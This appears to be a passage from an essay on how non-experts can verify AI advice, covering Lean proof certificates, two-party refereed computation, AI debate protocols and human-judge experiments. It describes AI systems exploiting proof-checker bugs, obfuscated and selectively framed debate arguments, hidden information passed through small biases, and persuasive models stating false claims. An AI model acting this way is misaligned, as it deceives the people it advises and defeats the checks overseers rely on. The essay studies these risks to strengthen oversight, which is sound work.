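Records, credentials and head counts are evidence about advisers. A principal can sometimes also check the advice itself, even without the skill to produce it, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people could work out in their heads which two numbers multiply to give 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 does. If an adviser's answer comes with a check like that, the principal doesn't need to know whether the adviser is honest, competent or human.

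### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics is the easiest case. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains the conjecture with a square table of four numbers, a and b above c and d. The table's *determinant* is ad − bc, and its *permanent* is ad + bc. For a table with 13 rows and columns, each formula has more than six billion terms written out in full. Mathematicians have long had a shortcut for the determinant. The two proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Specialists write this result as VP ≠ VNP.

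Hardly anyone can follow these proofs, but both companies also supplied them in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program, the *kernel*, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The kernel involves no AI, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Anthropic's proof passed three independently built checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. A clerk with no mathematical skill can download the files, follow the instructions and see whether a checker accepts them.

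Experts now rely on Lean in much the same way. On 24 November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges you must walk along to get from one corner of a many-sided solid to another. On a cube, you never need more than three. The conjecture, as stated in Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026), was that the number needed is always at most some polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of faces. Kalai had run a public collaboration in 2010 to try to settle it. Huiberts had not looked at the disproof when writing *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, but believed it because it came with a Lean certificate.

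Huiberts does research in optimisation and could work out what the result meant, which a layperson couldn't. The conjecture matters because the simplex method, a standard procedure for problems such as scheduling and shipping, moves from corner to corner of a solid like these. The disproof means that the textbook version of the method cannot always be fast. But the smallest solid in OpenAI's construction has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, and practical programs use tricks that the textbook version leaves out. A transport minister who heard only that AI had proved the simplex method slow might cancel a good scheduling system. No checker could detect that mistake, because the error is in what the minister inferred from a correct proof.

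Some proofs are now too long for anyone to read. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, he published about 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean ran them through its checker and announced the next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof.

Proof checkers can have faults too. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. (The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1.) skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' explanation that the file exploited a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to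 a short proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows, and the developers issued a fix within an hour. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug. But Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) warns that one file could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda, as Kumar had demonstrated.

Independent checkers therefore protect well against accidents, since two programmers seldom make the same mistake, but less well against an author who looks for a different flaw in each checker. A company that rewards an AI system for getting proofs accepted may be training it to do this. A principal still has much less to worry about than before, because the developers only have to get a short program right and every repair protects all later proofs.

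### Confirming that the theorem is the right one

A proof checker such as Lean establishes that a formal statement is true, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what the principal thinks it means, and it is easy to write one that doesn't. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every whole number both even and odd is greater than a trillion, because no such numbers exist. A mistake in a formal statement's conditions can likewise leave it applying to nothing, and a correct proof of it is then no use to the principal.

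Checking that a theorem is stated correctly is usually much easier than following its proof. In August 2026 Claude spent eleven days writing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to Anthropic, the only Lean that the people involved wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. That statement is very simple: if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. In Goldman's terms, the theorem's meaning is almost exoteric, while its proof is thoroughly esoteric.

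To check that a formal theorem states the Riemann hypothesis, the principal needs help from someone who knows what the zeta function is. News Maven's *17 million lines of code to solve a 167-year-old enigma* reports that the Lean community compared the formal theorem with the standard statement and found that they matched. When OpenAI released ten results in August, it listed the main formal statements separately. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader could check the translation by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. Far more people can read a definition than could have found the proof, so the principal has many more experts to choose from.

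A certificate may also cover less than the paper published with it. In December OpenAI posted six papers about shapes that match the four-dimensional sphere in their overall form but not in their *smooth structure*, which determines how calculus works on them. One such shape is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof that one exists. But GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers also claim there are infinitely many. Someone who assumed the certificate covered everything in the six papers would be relying on claims that Lean had not checked.

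The written explanation can even be wrong when the theorem is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a recent ChatGPT model to put into Lean a faulty argument for a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 where the correct value is 1. The model produced a valid Lean proof by using the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Anyone who looked only at the Lean certificate would have concluded that the original argument was sound.

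The same three mathematicians compared OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with its Lean version. In one place the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, and the Lean version uses five. In another, both the bound and the argument for it are different. These differences do not cast doubt on the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. A principal who needs only the answer can ignore the mismatch, but an engineer who wants to use one of the paper's intermediate estimates would have to check whether the Lean version proves the same estimate.

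### Settling a dispute between two computers

Few of a leader's questions have answers that can be written in Lean. But when two advisers carry out the same long calculation and reach different results, the leader can find out which one made a mistake without repeating the work. In 1997, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied what a weak referee can learn from two powerful opponents. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum later developed a practical method for customers who outsource computing to companies they don't trust.

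Suppose two AI systems have projected the cost of the state pension, using the same data and the same rules. Each calculation has a million steps, and the totals differ. The finance minister's referee, who can add and multiply but knows nothing about pensions, can proceed like this:

1. Each system commits to its calculation by handing over a short digital fingerprint of its complete working, so that it cannot change any step later.
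2. The referee asks both systems for their figures after step 500,000. If these match, the calculations diverged in the second half. If they don't, the calculations diverged in the first half.
3. The referee halves the disputed stretch again, and keeps doing so until it contains a single step. The systems agree on the figures before this step and disagree on the figures after it.
4. The referee carries out that one step and rejects the system that got it wrong.

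Twenty halvings are enough for a million steps, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A calculation a thousand times as long takes only ten more rounds.

The method assumes that at least one of the two systems has done the whole calculation correctly. If both make the same mistake, they agree on the total and the referee has nothing to investigate. This could easily happen with two systems built on similar models, because such models often share errors. If they make different mistakes, the referee will catch one system's mistake and may wrongly accept the other's total. The method also checks only whether a system has followed the rules, so if a minister gives both systems an outdated birth rate, the total will be wrong even if they calculate it correctly.

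*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) applies the same idea to choosing between two forecasting systems. In its example, a researcher has two AI models that predict how proteins interact, but checking any one prediction would take an expensive laboratory experiment. Each model has an advocate with a laboratory. The researcher picks a random set of proteins, and both advocates report what the experiments show for each. If their reports differ, the researcher runs one of the disputed experiments to find out which advocate misreported it, then uses the other advocate's results for all the proteins.

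With one experiment, the researcher can therefore choose nearly as well as if they had tested the whole sample. In the simplest setting, a more elaborate version of the method selects a model whose error rate exceeds the better one's by at most a small percentage that the researcher chooses, even if both rates are tiny. With a single advocate, the researcher would have to run almost every possible experiment to achieve this. But the advocates may have to do an enormous amount of work, and the method relies more on one of them being honest than it did in the pension case. If the researcher finds one false report from an advocate, they reject everything that advocate has said and accept everything the other has said. This is reasonable if one advocate is known to be honest, but rash if both are merely careless.

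### Letting AI systems argue

Both the Lean kernel and the pension referee need steps that a machine could carry out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a similar procedure for arguments in ordinary language. In *debate*, two AI systems give opposite answers to a question, then take turns supporting their own answer and attacking the other's. A human judge, who could not have answered the question, decides which system has won, and the developer trains the systems by rewarding them for winning. Lying is meant to be a losing strategy, because an equally capable opponent can point out the lie to the judge.

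*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a company's software. An opposing system claims that one function will return the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes only the step that uses someone else's code. The first system cites that code's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company has a different version installed. The judge can then settle the dispute by checking which version is installed, without reading the rest of the program.

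Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about which problems such a judge can settle. It uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The judge's work can grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question. Working alone, this judge can settle the problems in the class P. If an adviser supplies a written solution to check, the judge can also confirm any correct "yes" answer in the larger class NP. With two debaters of unlimited ability, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, no matter how long it took. Most specialists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

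Board games show where debate's extra power comes from. Suppose we want to know whether White can force a win from a given position within 50 moves. A complete written proof would have to answer every possible sequence of replies by Black, which would make it far too long to check. Two debaters can play the game instead. If White can force a win, the debater playing White will win whatever the other does, and the judge only has to recognise a finished game. The debate follows one path through an enormous argument, and each side has an incentive to choose the path on which the other is most likely to be wrong.

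The judge doesn't even have to read the whole debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits (single yes-or-no entries) of the record a judge must inspect. They describe a computation as a network of *gates*, each of which combines two bits into one. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and the three bits at that gate. For a network of s gates, the total is

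log₂(s) + 3

bits, which comes to only 23 for a million gates and 33 for a billion. Bob's 20-bit pointer does the same job as the referee's 20 halvings, because each bit cuts the disputed region in half. The paper also proves that a similarly small number of bits, proportional to the logarithm of the question's length, is enough for every problem that debate can settle at all.

However, a judge who reads only 23 bits may still have a lot of thinking to do. In the theorem, every gate follows a rule that the judge already knows, but in a debate about tax policy, a single bit might be the answer to whether two towns are similar enough to compare, which could take a judge weeks to decide. Like the earlier theorem, this one assumes that Bob can always find the mistake.

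### When nobody can find the mistake

In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater could exploit that last assumption with an *obfuscated argument*, which divides a question into parts so that one part must be false but nobody can tell which. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments had also turned up in earlier practical work on debate, without anyone designing them.

For example, suppose x is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and Alice falsely asserts that x is prime. A standard test quickly shows that x is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The security of the widely used RSA encryption system depends on this. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and asserts that none contains a factor of x. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of the ten assertions is false, but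 not which. If he guesses the right range, Alice divides it into ten again, so he would need about 300 lucky guesses in a row to find the factor.

The judge then sees Alice defend each point successfully while Bob insists that there is a mistake somewhere. Alice wins with a false claim if the judge requires Bob to locate the mistake, but if the judge accepts Bob's word, Bob can defeat any long argument, even a correct one. Human experts have this problem too. An economist may be confident that a 90-page paper on the minimum wage is wrong, because a dozen better studies found the opposite, but unable to find the mistake in it.

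One solution is to make Alice write out every step of her argument. In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published *doubly-efficient debate*, in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, whatever the opponent does. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version for human judgements that may vary between occasions. Alice gives a probability for the result of each step, and Bob can stop her at any point. The judge then works out that step many times and compares the average result with Alice's probability. If she was off by more than a small margin, she loses; otherwise Bob does.

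The number of times the judge has to repeat the step doesn't depend on the length of the argument. But with the constants used in the proof, which weren't chosen to be practical, it is at least 19 million even when errors don't grow from step to step. The bigger drawback is that Alice has to produce the whole argument in a form that a human could judge. In the software example, she would have to document how and why every piece of the program works.

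### Arguments that depend on too much going right

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets Bob say that there is a mistake somewhere without finding it. Alice divides her claim into parts, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on that part until they reach a question that the human judge can answer. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she has the direction right, and loses in proportion to it if she doesn't.

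Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob says that each claim is 90 per cent likely to be true and that exactly one is false. Alice's argument needs all ten to be true, so Bob can be certain that it fails. To gain, she has to find a claim on which his 90 per cent is badly wrong. She will probably pick a true one, where he is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten smaller claims in the next round, he will be off by about 0.01. Obfuscation gains her almost nothing, because she can't find the flaw either.

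Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this in general with a moderate multiple of Alice's computing effort, but only if Alice divides each claim into only a few parts. The bound on Bob's effort grows more than eightfold with each part she adds.

The procedure also makes life harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can cast a little doubt on many true claims at once. She is sure of being able to win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts do not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong,

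P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

If the conclusion needs all ten parts to be true, ρ is 10, so a 1 per cent doubt about each part can become a 10 per cent doubt about the conclusion. If the conclusion is that most studies of a drug show that it works, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If Alice has no stable argument, she may lose even though she is right. The designers chose that side to err on, since the procedure cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones. (Stability is hard to define correctly. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of its definition, and three of the present authors found and fixed the error.)

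*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler procedure for the same class of problems. After Alice divides her claim into parts, Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses immediately, or choose one part to debate further. He doesn't need to know where the mistake is, because a random choice has a reasonable chance of finding it.

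In their example, Alice has to show that most of the 99 published papers on a question support some claim. If she has lied, enough of the papers on her list must be wrong, or not support the claim, to bring her total down to 49. The table shows how many papers Bob would have to pick at random from her list to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those bad papers.

| Papers Alice lists in support | Papers that must be bad if she is lying | Papers Bob must check |
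|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 48 |
| 55 | 6 | 21 |
| 66 | 17 | 10 |
| 80 | 31 | 6 |

If her list has 50 papers, Bob has to check nearly all of them, so he objects that the argument is too sensitive. If it has 66, he has to check only ten. A minister's assistant could use this method without any AI. If an adviser says the literature is two to one in favour of a policy, the assistant can pick ten of the favourable papers at random and ask an independent economist whether each one is sound and supports the policy. If all ten pass, the claimed majority is unlikely to be false.

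Debate saves more checking when the papers themselves rest on further evidence. If every claim divides into 99 parts and the argument goes three levels down, there are 99³, or about 970,000, basic claims to check. If Alice has about a two-thirds majority at every level, ρ is 4, so a single random path has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of ending at a false claim whenever she is lying. About 190 such debates would catch her 95 per cent of the time, and the judge answers one question at the end of each.

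Li and colleagues also prove that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on each individual question, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee for Bob holds only on average over many questions, and his winning strategy depends on Alice's. A developer training a system on millions of questions can accept an average guarantee, but a leader who faces one irreversible decision would much prefer the stronger one. Finally, they show that if the best way of dividing up a question over d levels has a sensitivity of ρ at each level, finding a false claim takes on the order of ρᵈ questions to the judge. No procedure that uses only the judge's answers can avoid this, so further progress would have to come from knowing something about how people judge.

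### True arguments with a second purpose

All these theorems are about whether the judge reaches the right verdict. A debater can help the judge do that and still mislead them about something else. Suppose an AI system correctly argues to a minister that a port needs dredging. There may be twenty true arguments that would win the debate, and the system could choose the five that mention one contractor's past successes. The minister makes the right decision about the port but also leaves with a good opinion of the contractor, which nobody in the debate had any reason to challenge.

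Holland and colleagues analyse this possibility for doubly-efficient debate. Alice has to give a probability for each step, but the judge can't penalise her for tiny errors. She can therefore shift all her figures slightly in one direction to pass on information unrelated to the question. One coin toss reveals almost nothing about whether a coin favours heads or tails by 51 to 49, but 10,000 tosses reveal which it is about 98 per cent of the time. Similarly, the information Alice passes on is negligible at any one step but can grow in proportion to the number of steps, while her chance of winning the debate stays high.

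Their partial remedy is to have the judge look at runs of consecutive steps as well as single ones, since a persistent bias is easier to detect over many steps. This makes more work for the judge and only limits the trick they studied. It wouldn't help with the port, where every argument is accurate and the bias comes entirely from which arguments are selected. A minister could reduce that risk by asking the opposing system a separate question, such as what false beliefs a listener would form after hearing the other side. But the opposing system needs an incentive to answer well, and under the usual rules it gets no reward for pointing out a side effect that doesn't change the verdict.

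### How much of a policy dispute breaks down this way

For any of these procedures to help a leader, the question has to divide into parts, everyone has to accept the rule for combining the parts into an answer, and somebody has to be able to judge the smallest parts correctly. Mathematical proofs meet all three conditions. Policy disputes usually meet them only in places, as Lindemann's bombing estimate shows. It looks ideal for this treatment, because he set it out as a short series of factors to multiply:

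| Part of the estimate | What a debate could reduce it to | Could Churchill have judged that? |
|---|---|---|
| The multiplication | Individual sums | Yes |
| 10,000 bombers by mid-1943 | Earlier production forecasts and actual deliveries | Partly |
| Half the bombs on built-up areas | The photographic study of where bombers went | Partly |
| 100 to 200 people homeless per ton | The records from Hull and Birmingham | Yes for Britain, not for Germany |
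| Homelessness breaks a country's spirit | Opinions about German morale | No |

The two sides had started with different inputs, but nobody disputed the multiplication, so a referee who halved the calculation to look for a faulty step would have found none.

Debate could have done more with those inputs. Tizard expected 7,000 bombers instead of 10,000, and someone arguing for him could have shown Churchill last year's production forecasts next to last year's deliveries, which Churchill could have compared as well as anyone. On accuracy, Tizard's advocate needed only to cite the study that Lindemann himself had started, which had found that most sorties missed their targets by miles. Lindemann could have replied that bombs which miss a factory may still hit houses, and that better navigational aids were coming. An assistant with a map could have looked into the first reply. The second was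 a forecast about equipment that crews had not yet used in quantity, and Churchill could not have checked it even by asking more questions.

A debate would also have shown how quickly errors in the inputs multiply. At the middle of Lindemann's range, 150 people per ton, his 200,000 useful tons would make 30 million people homeless, more than the 22 million in the towns he had counted. Using Tizard's figure for bombers reduces the result to 21 million, and using only his figure for accuracy reduces it to 15 million, still more than half of the people in those towns. Using both reduces it to 10.5 million, which is less than half, so Lindemann's conclusion that bombing could drive most of them out of their homes no longer follows. If Churchill had thought each of the four inputs (bombers, tons per bomber, accuracy and homelessness per ton) 80 per cent likely to be good enough, and their errors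 unrelated, he should have given only a 41 per cent chance that all four were. He could have worked that out without settling any of the technical questions.

The claim about morale, by contrast, doesn't divide into simpler claims. The survey of Hull and Birmingham was relevant evidence, but a judge would still have had to decide whether Germans under much heavier bombing would react as the British had. An opponent can point out that this step is weak, but the judge then has to form an opinion on the same esoteric question they needed advice on.

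Step-by-step checking can also miss what an argument leaves out. Churchill had to choose between using aircraft to bomb German towns and using them against submarines, but Lindemann's paper gave no figure for what they could have done against submarines. Someone could have verified every line of it and found no error. In a debate, Tizard's side could raise the omission, but that would change the question, and the judge would need a new rule for combining the answers, such as how many tons of shipping saved are worth one German town destroyed. Li and colleagues assume that everyone has agreed on such a rule before the debate starts, but in politics people often disagree most about the rule itself.

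Questions about Furman's 90-page paper on the minimum wage would divide in a similar way. A clerk can confirm that the data match what the statistics office published. If two AI systems rerun the analysis and get different results, a referee can trace the difference to a single line of code. Someone can check a random sample of the cited studies to see whether they support what the paper takes from them. An economist has to judge whether the paper compares the right groups of workers, and debate can at best narrow the question the economist must answer. The minister has to decide how much unemployment would be acceptable in exchange for higher wages.

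## What happens when non-experts judge the arguments

Even after splitting a dispute into parts, a minister has to judge some of them by listening to people argue. Goldman distinguishes two ways this can help. With *direct* argumentative justification, a novice comes to see that an argument's premises are true and support its conclusion. With *indirect* argumentative justification, the novice can't judge the argument, but infers from how two experts argue which of them knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

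Goldman's main example of the indirect kind is *dialectical superiority*. Suppose Maria has an apparent rebuttal for every piece of evidence Paul offers, while Paul never manages to answer hers. A novice can't tell whether Maria's rebuttals are sound, but the best explanation of the pattern may be that she knows the subject better. Goldman thinks quick, smooth replies are also evidence of knowledge, but much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are. He cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for a convincing one, as they do in adversarial courts.

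Paul's silence is weaker evidence against him if experts who are right also often run out of answers. If he would leave Maria's evidence unanswered in 60 per cent of debates when he is wrong and in 20 per cent when he is right, his silence favours Maria by 3 to 1, because it is three times as likely when he is wrong. But if he always has an answer, the novice learns nothing from the fact that he replied. Lindemann, for example, answered Tizard's corrections by saying that the effects would be catastrophic anyway, which did not defend his numbers.

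Language models can almost always produce more arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. One argued that the government had shut a working industry out of the country, and pointed to Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. The other argued that the government had merely ended some exploratory research, since nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A reader who remembers Concorde can settle this directly, but both sides sound plausible to anyone else.

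### What debate added to a single persuasive adviser

Experiments on AI debate usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which one AI adviser argues for a single answer and the judge may ask questions. The researchers assign the answer so that the adviser defends the correct one half the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested judges on questions about long texts that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a lone consultant. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges further, but a stronger consultant made them less accurate, because they agreed with it more often whether or not it was right.

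Much of debate's advantage came from hiding the text from the judge. A lone consultant can leave out the sentence that ruins its case, but an opponent who has read the same text can quote it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier experiment, human judges made many of their mistakes under consultancy because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the advantage weakens when judges can read the text. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) used weaker AI models as judges and added problems in mathematics, coding and logic, which involved no hidden text. On these problems, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

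A minister with ten minutes to read a 90-page paper is much like Khan's judges. If two advisers argue opposite sides, one can point the minister to a footnote on page 60 that weakens the paper's case. But if the footnote is about a statistical method, the minister may read it and still be unable to judge it, and Kenton's results are then a better guide than Khan's.

### Following the model as the baseline

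Consultancy is also an easy method to beat. An adviser who is right half the time on yes-or-no questions is no more accurate than a coin flip. A real adviser is usually right more often than the principal, who can then match its accuracy, as Raz argued, by following it every time. If an adviser is right 75 per cent of the time, a judge who studies its arguments for an hour and ends up right 71 per cent of the time would have done four percentage points better by deferring without studying them.

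In the first study in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question unaided, questioned a GPT model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after the conversation, but they would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had copied the model's earlier answers.

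Participants scored 71 per cent overall, four points below the model. The model had given wrong answers to 192 of the 768 questions, and participants got 72 of those right, but they must also have got about 100 questions wrong that the model had got right. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that catching contradictions will work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

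Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers, in effect a one-round debate. Their final accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. However, they moved less towards the model's answer and were clearly more accurate on the questions it had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison on those questions, so it needs to be replicated. Participants who had read both sides gave slightly worse probabilities overall, probably because the other group trusted the model more and it was usually right.

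The second study gave people much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75 per cent of the time, and its argument for that answer. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. People with the list were right 73 per cent of the time, and people without it 74 per cent. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggested points were likely to help.

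More worryingly, research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. A later group, which earned $15 for each correct answer, also became more confident in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people raised their confidence in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. Suppose a wrong argument makes ten claims, nine of them true. Someone who checks three at random has a 70 per cent chance of finding all three true. If an argument for the right answer would always pass this check, a pass should raise a credence of 0.75 to only 0.81. It probably feels like much stronger confirmation.

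Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and were right 73 per cent of the time. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while another two scored close to chance. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer made anyone less accurate, but the spread in their scores suggests that accuracy depends a lot on who does the checking.

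In earlier, more hopeful work, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people working with a language model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data on factual questions and found that longer conversations were associated with worse answers. Participants took an average of 4.5 turns when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong, and a repeat of the experiment gave 3.6 and 5.8. Harder questions may have taken longer, but the pattern also fits a policy of answering what you know and copying the model on everything else. A person who is certain of 30 per cent of the answers, and copies a model that is right 60 per cent of the time on the rest, will score 72 per cent without judging any arguments. The gain over the model alone shrinks as models correctly answer more of the questions that their users can already answer.

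### Debate with newer models

Later experiments have mostly kept consultancy as the comparison. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about Covid-19 with the help of GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63 to 70 per cent, while consultancy left it at about 60. Debate helped both groups about equally. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of the mainstream judges, who abandoned a correct answer in 23 per cent of consultancy sessions, compared with 9 per cent of debates.

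Debate's ten-point advantage is large, but it depends on the consultant being wrong half the time. Based on Rahman and colleagues' figures, judges ended up right in 84 per cent of sessions when the consultant was right and in 37 per cent when it was wrong. If they had reacted the same way to a consultant who was right three times out of four, they would have scored about 72 per cent. That is slightly more than they scored after a debate, but less than the 75 per cent they would have scored by always accepting the consultant's answer.

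Carro and colleagues ran the most recent large experiment with human judges, again with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. Their 507 participants judged statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, and the researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the people started with a false general belief about the topic. Those who read a debate went from 41 to 58 per cent correct. Those who questioned a single adviser went from 51 to 49 per cent. The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, which makes it fairer to look separately at people who began with a wrong answer and people who began with a right one:

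| What participants heard | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Two debaters | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |

The single adviser changed people's answers from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. Debate corrected no more mistakes than the adviser did, but people kept far more of their right answers. The numbers are small, though the Covid study's results go in the same direction. So hearing both sides may help mainly by stopping an adviser from talking people out of something true.

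Confidence was also a better guide to accuracy after a debate. Participants who heard one adviser became more confident, rising from 57 to 73 out of 100, but no more accurate. Among those who had read a debate, including some who went on to discuss it in groups, 61 per cent were right overall, compared with 75 per cent of the most confident quarter. Discussing the debate afterwards did not help. When Carro and colleagues instead combined the separate votes of three people who had read the same debate, the majority was right 62.5 per cent of the time, up from 43 per cent before the debate. A minister could easily copy this by having three aides read the arguments and vote before they talk to one another.

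Debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, and that of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48. The stronger judges already knew most of the answers, so the debaters could teach them little and might confuse them. A principal who hands the judging to a cheaper AI system therefore can't assume that debate will help that system as it helps people.

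Elasky and colleagues made the comparison needed to follow up Recchia's results. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its own solution, so it never had to argue for an answer it had judged wrong. In the debate condition, a second copy of the model could agree or object, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct solutions about as often as they did without debate.

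Debate helped only in pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge could then work through that input. In the two pairs where debate made no difference, judges checked much less once there was a critic, and treated its disagreement as one more opinion. In Goldman's terms, the critic helped when it gave the judge a direct reason, and was of little use when the judge treated its objection only as a sign of what the critic knew.

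Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference once the judge had seen the critic's first statement. If that holds for people, a minister should ask for one independent critique and use the remaining time to check its most specific claim. The finding is promising but tentative, because they tested only five pairs of models, all on problems with answers that a computer could verify.

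### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Goldman takes dialectical superiority as a sign that a speaker has a larger stock of information. Language models can display a large stock of information very easily, and this seems to be what makes them persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models and compared their opinions before and after. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals, and was 27 per cent more effective than just telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one percentage point.

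Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. But when they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation and only 62 per cent were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Two open models, one small and one large, became more persuasive but slightly less accurate when a separate model picked whichever of their replies it predicted would be most persuasive. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30 per cent of claims were false, six or seven per conversation.

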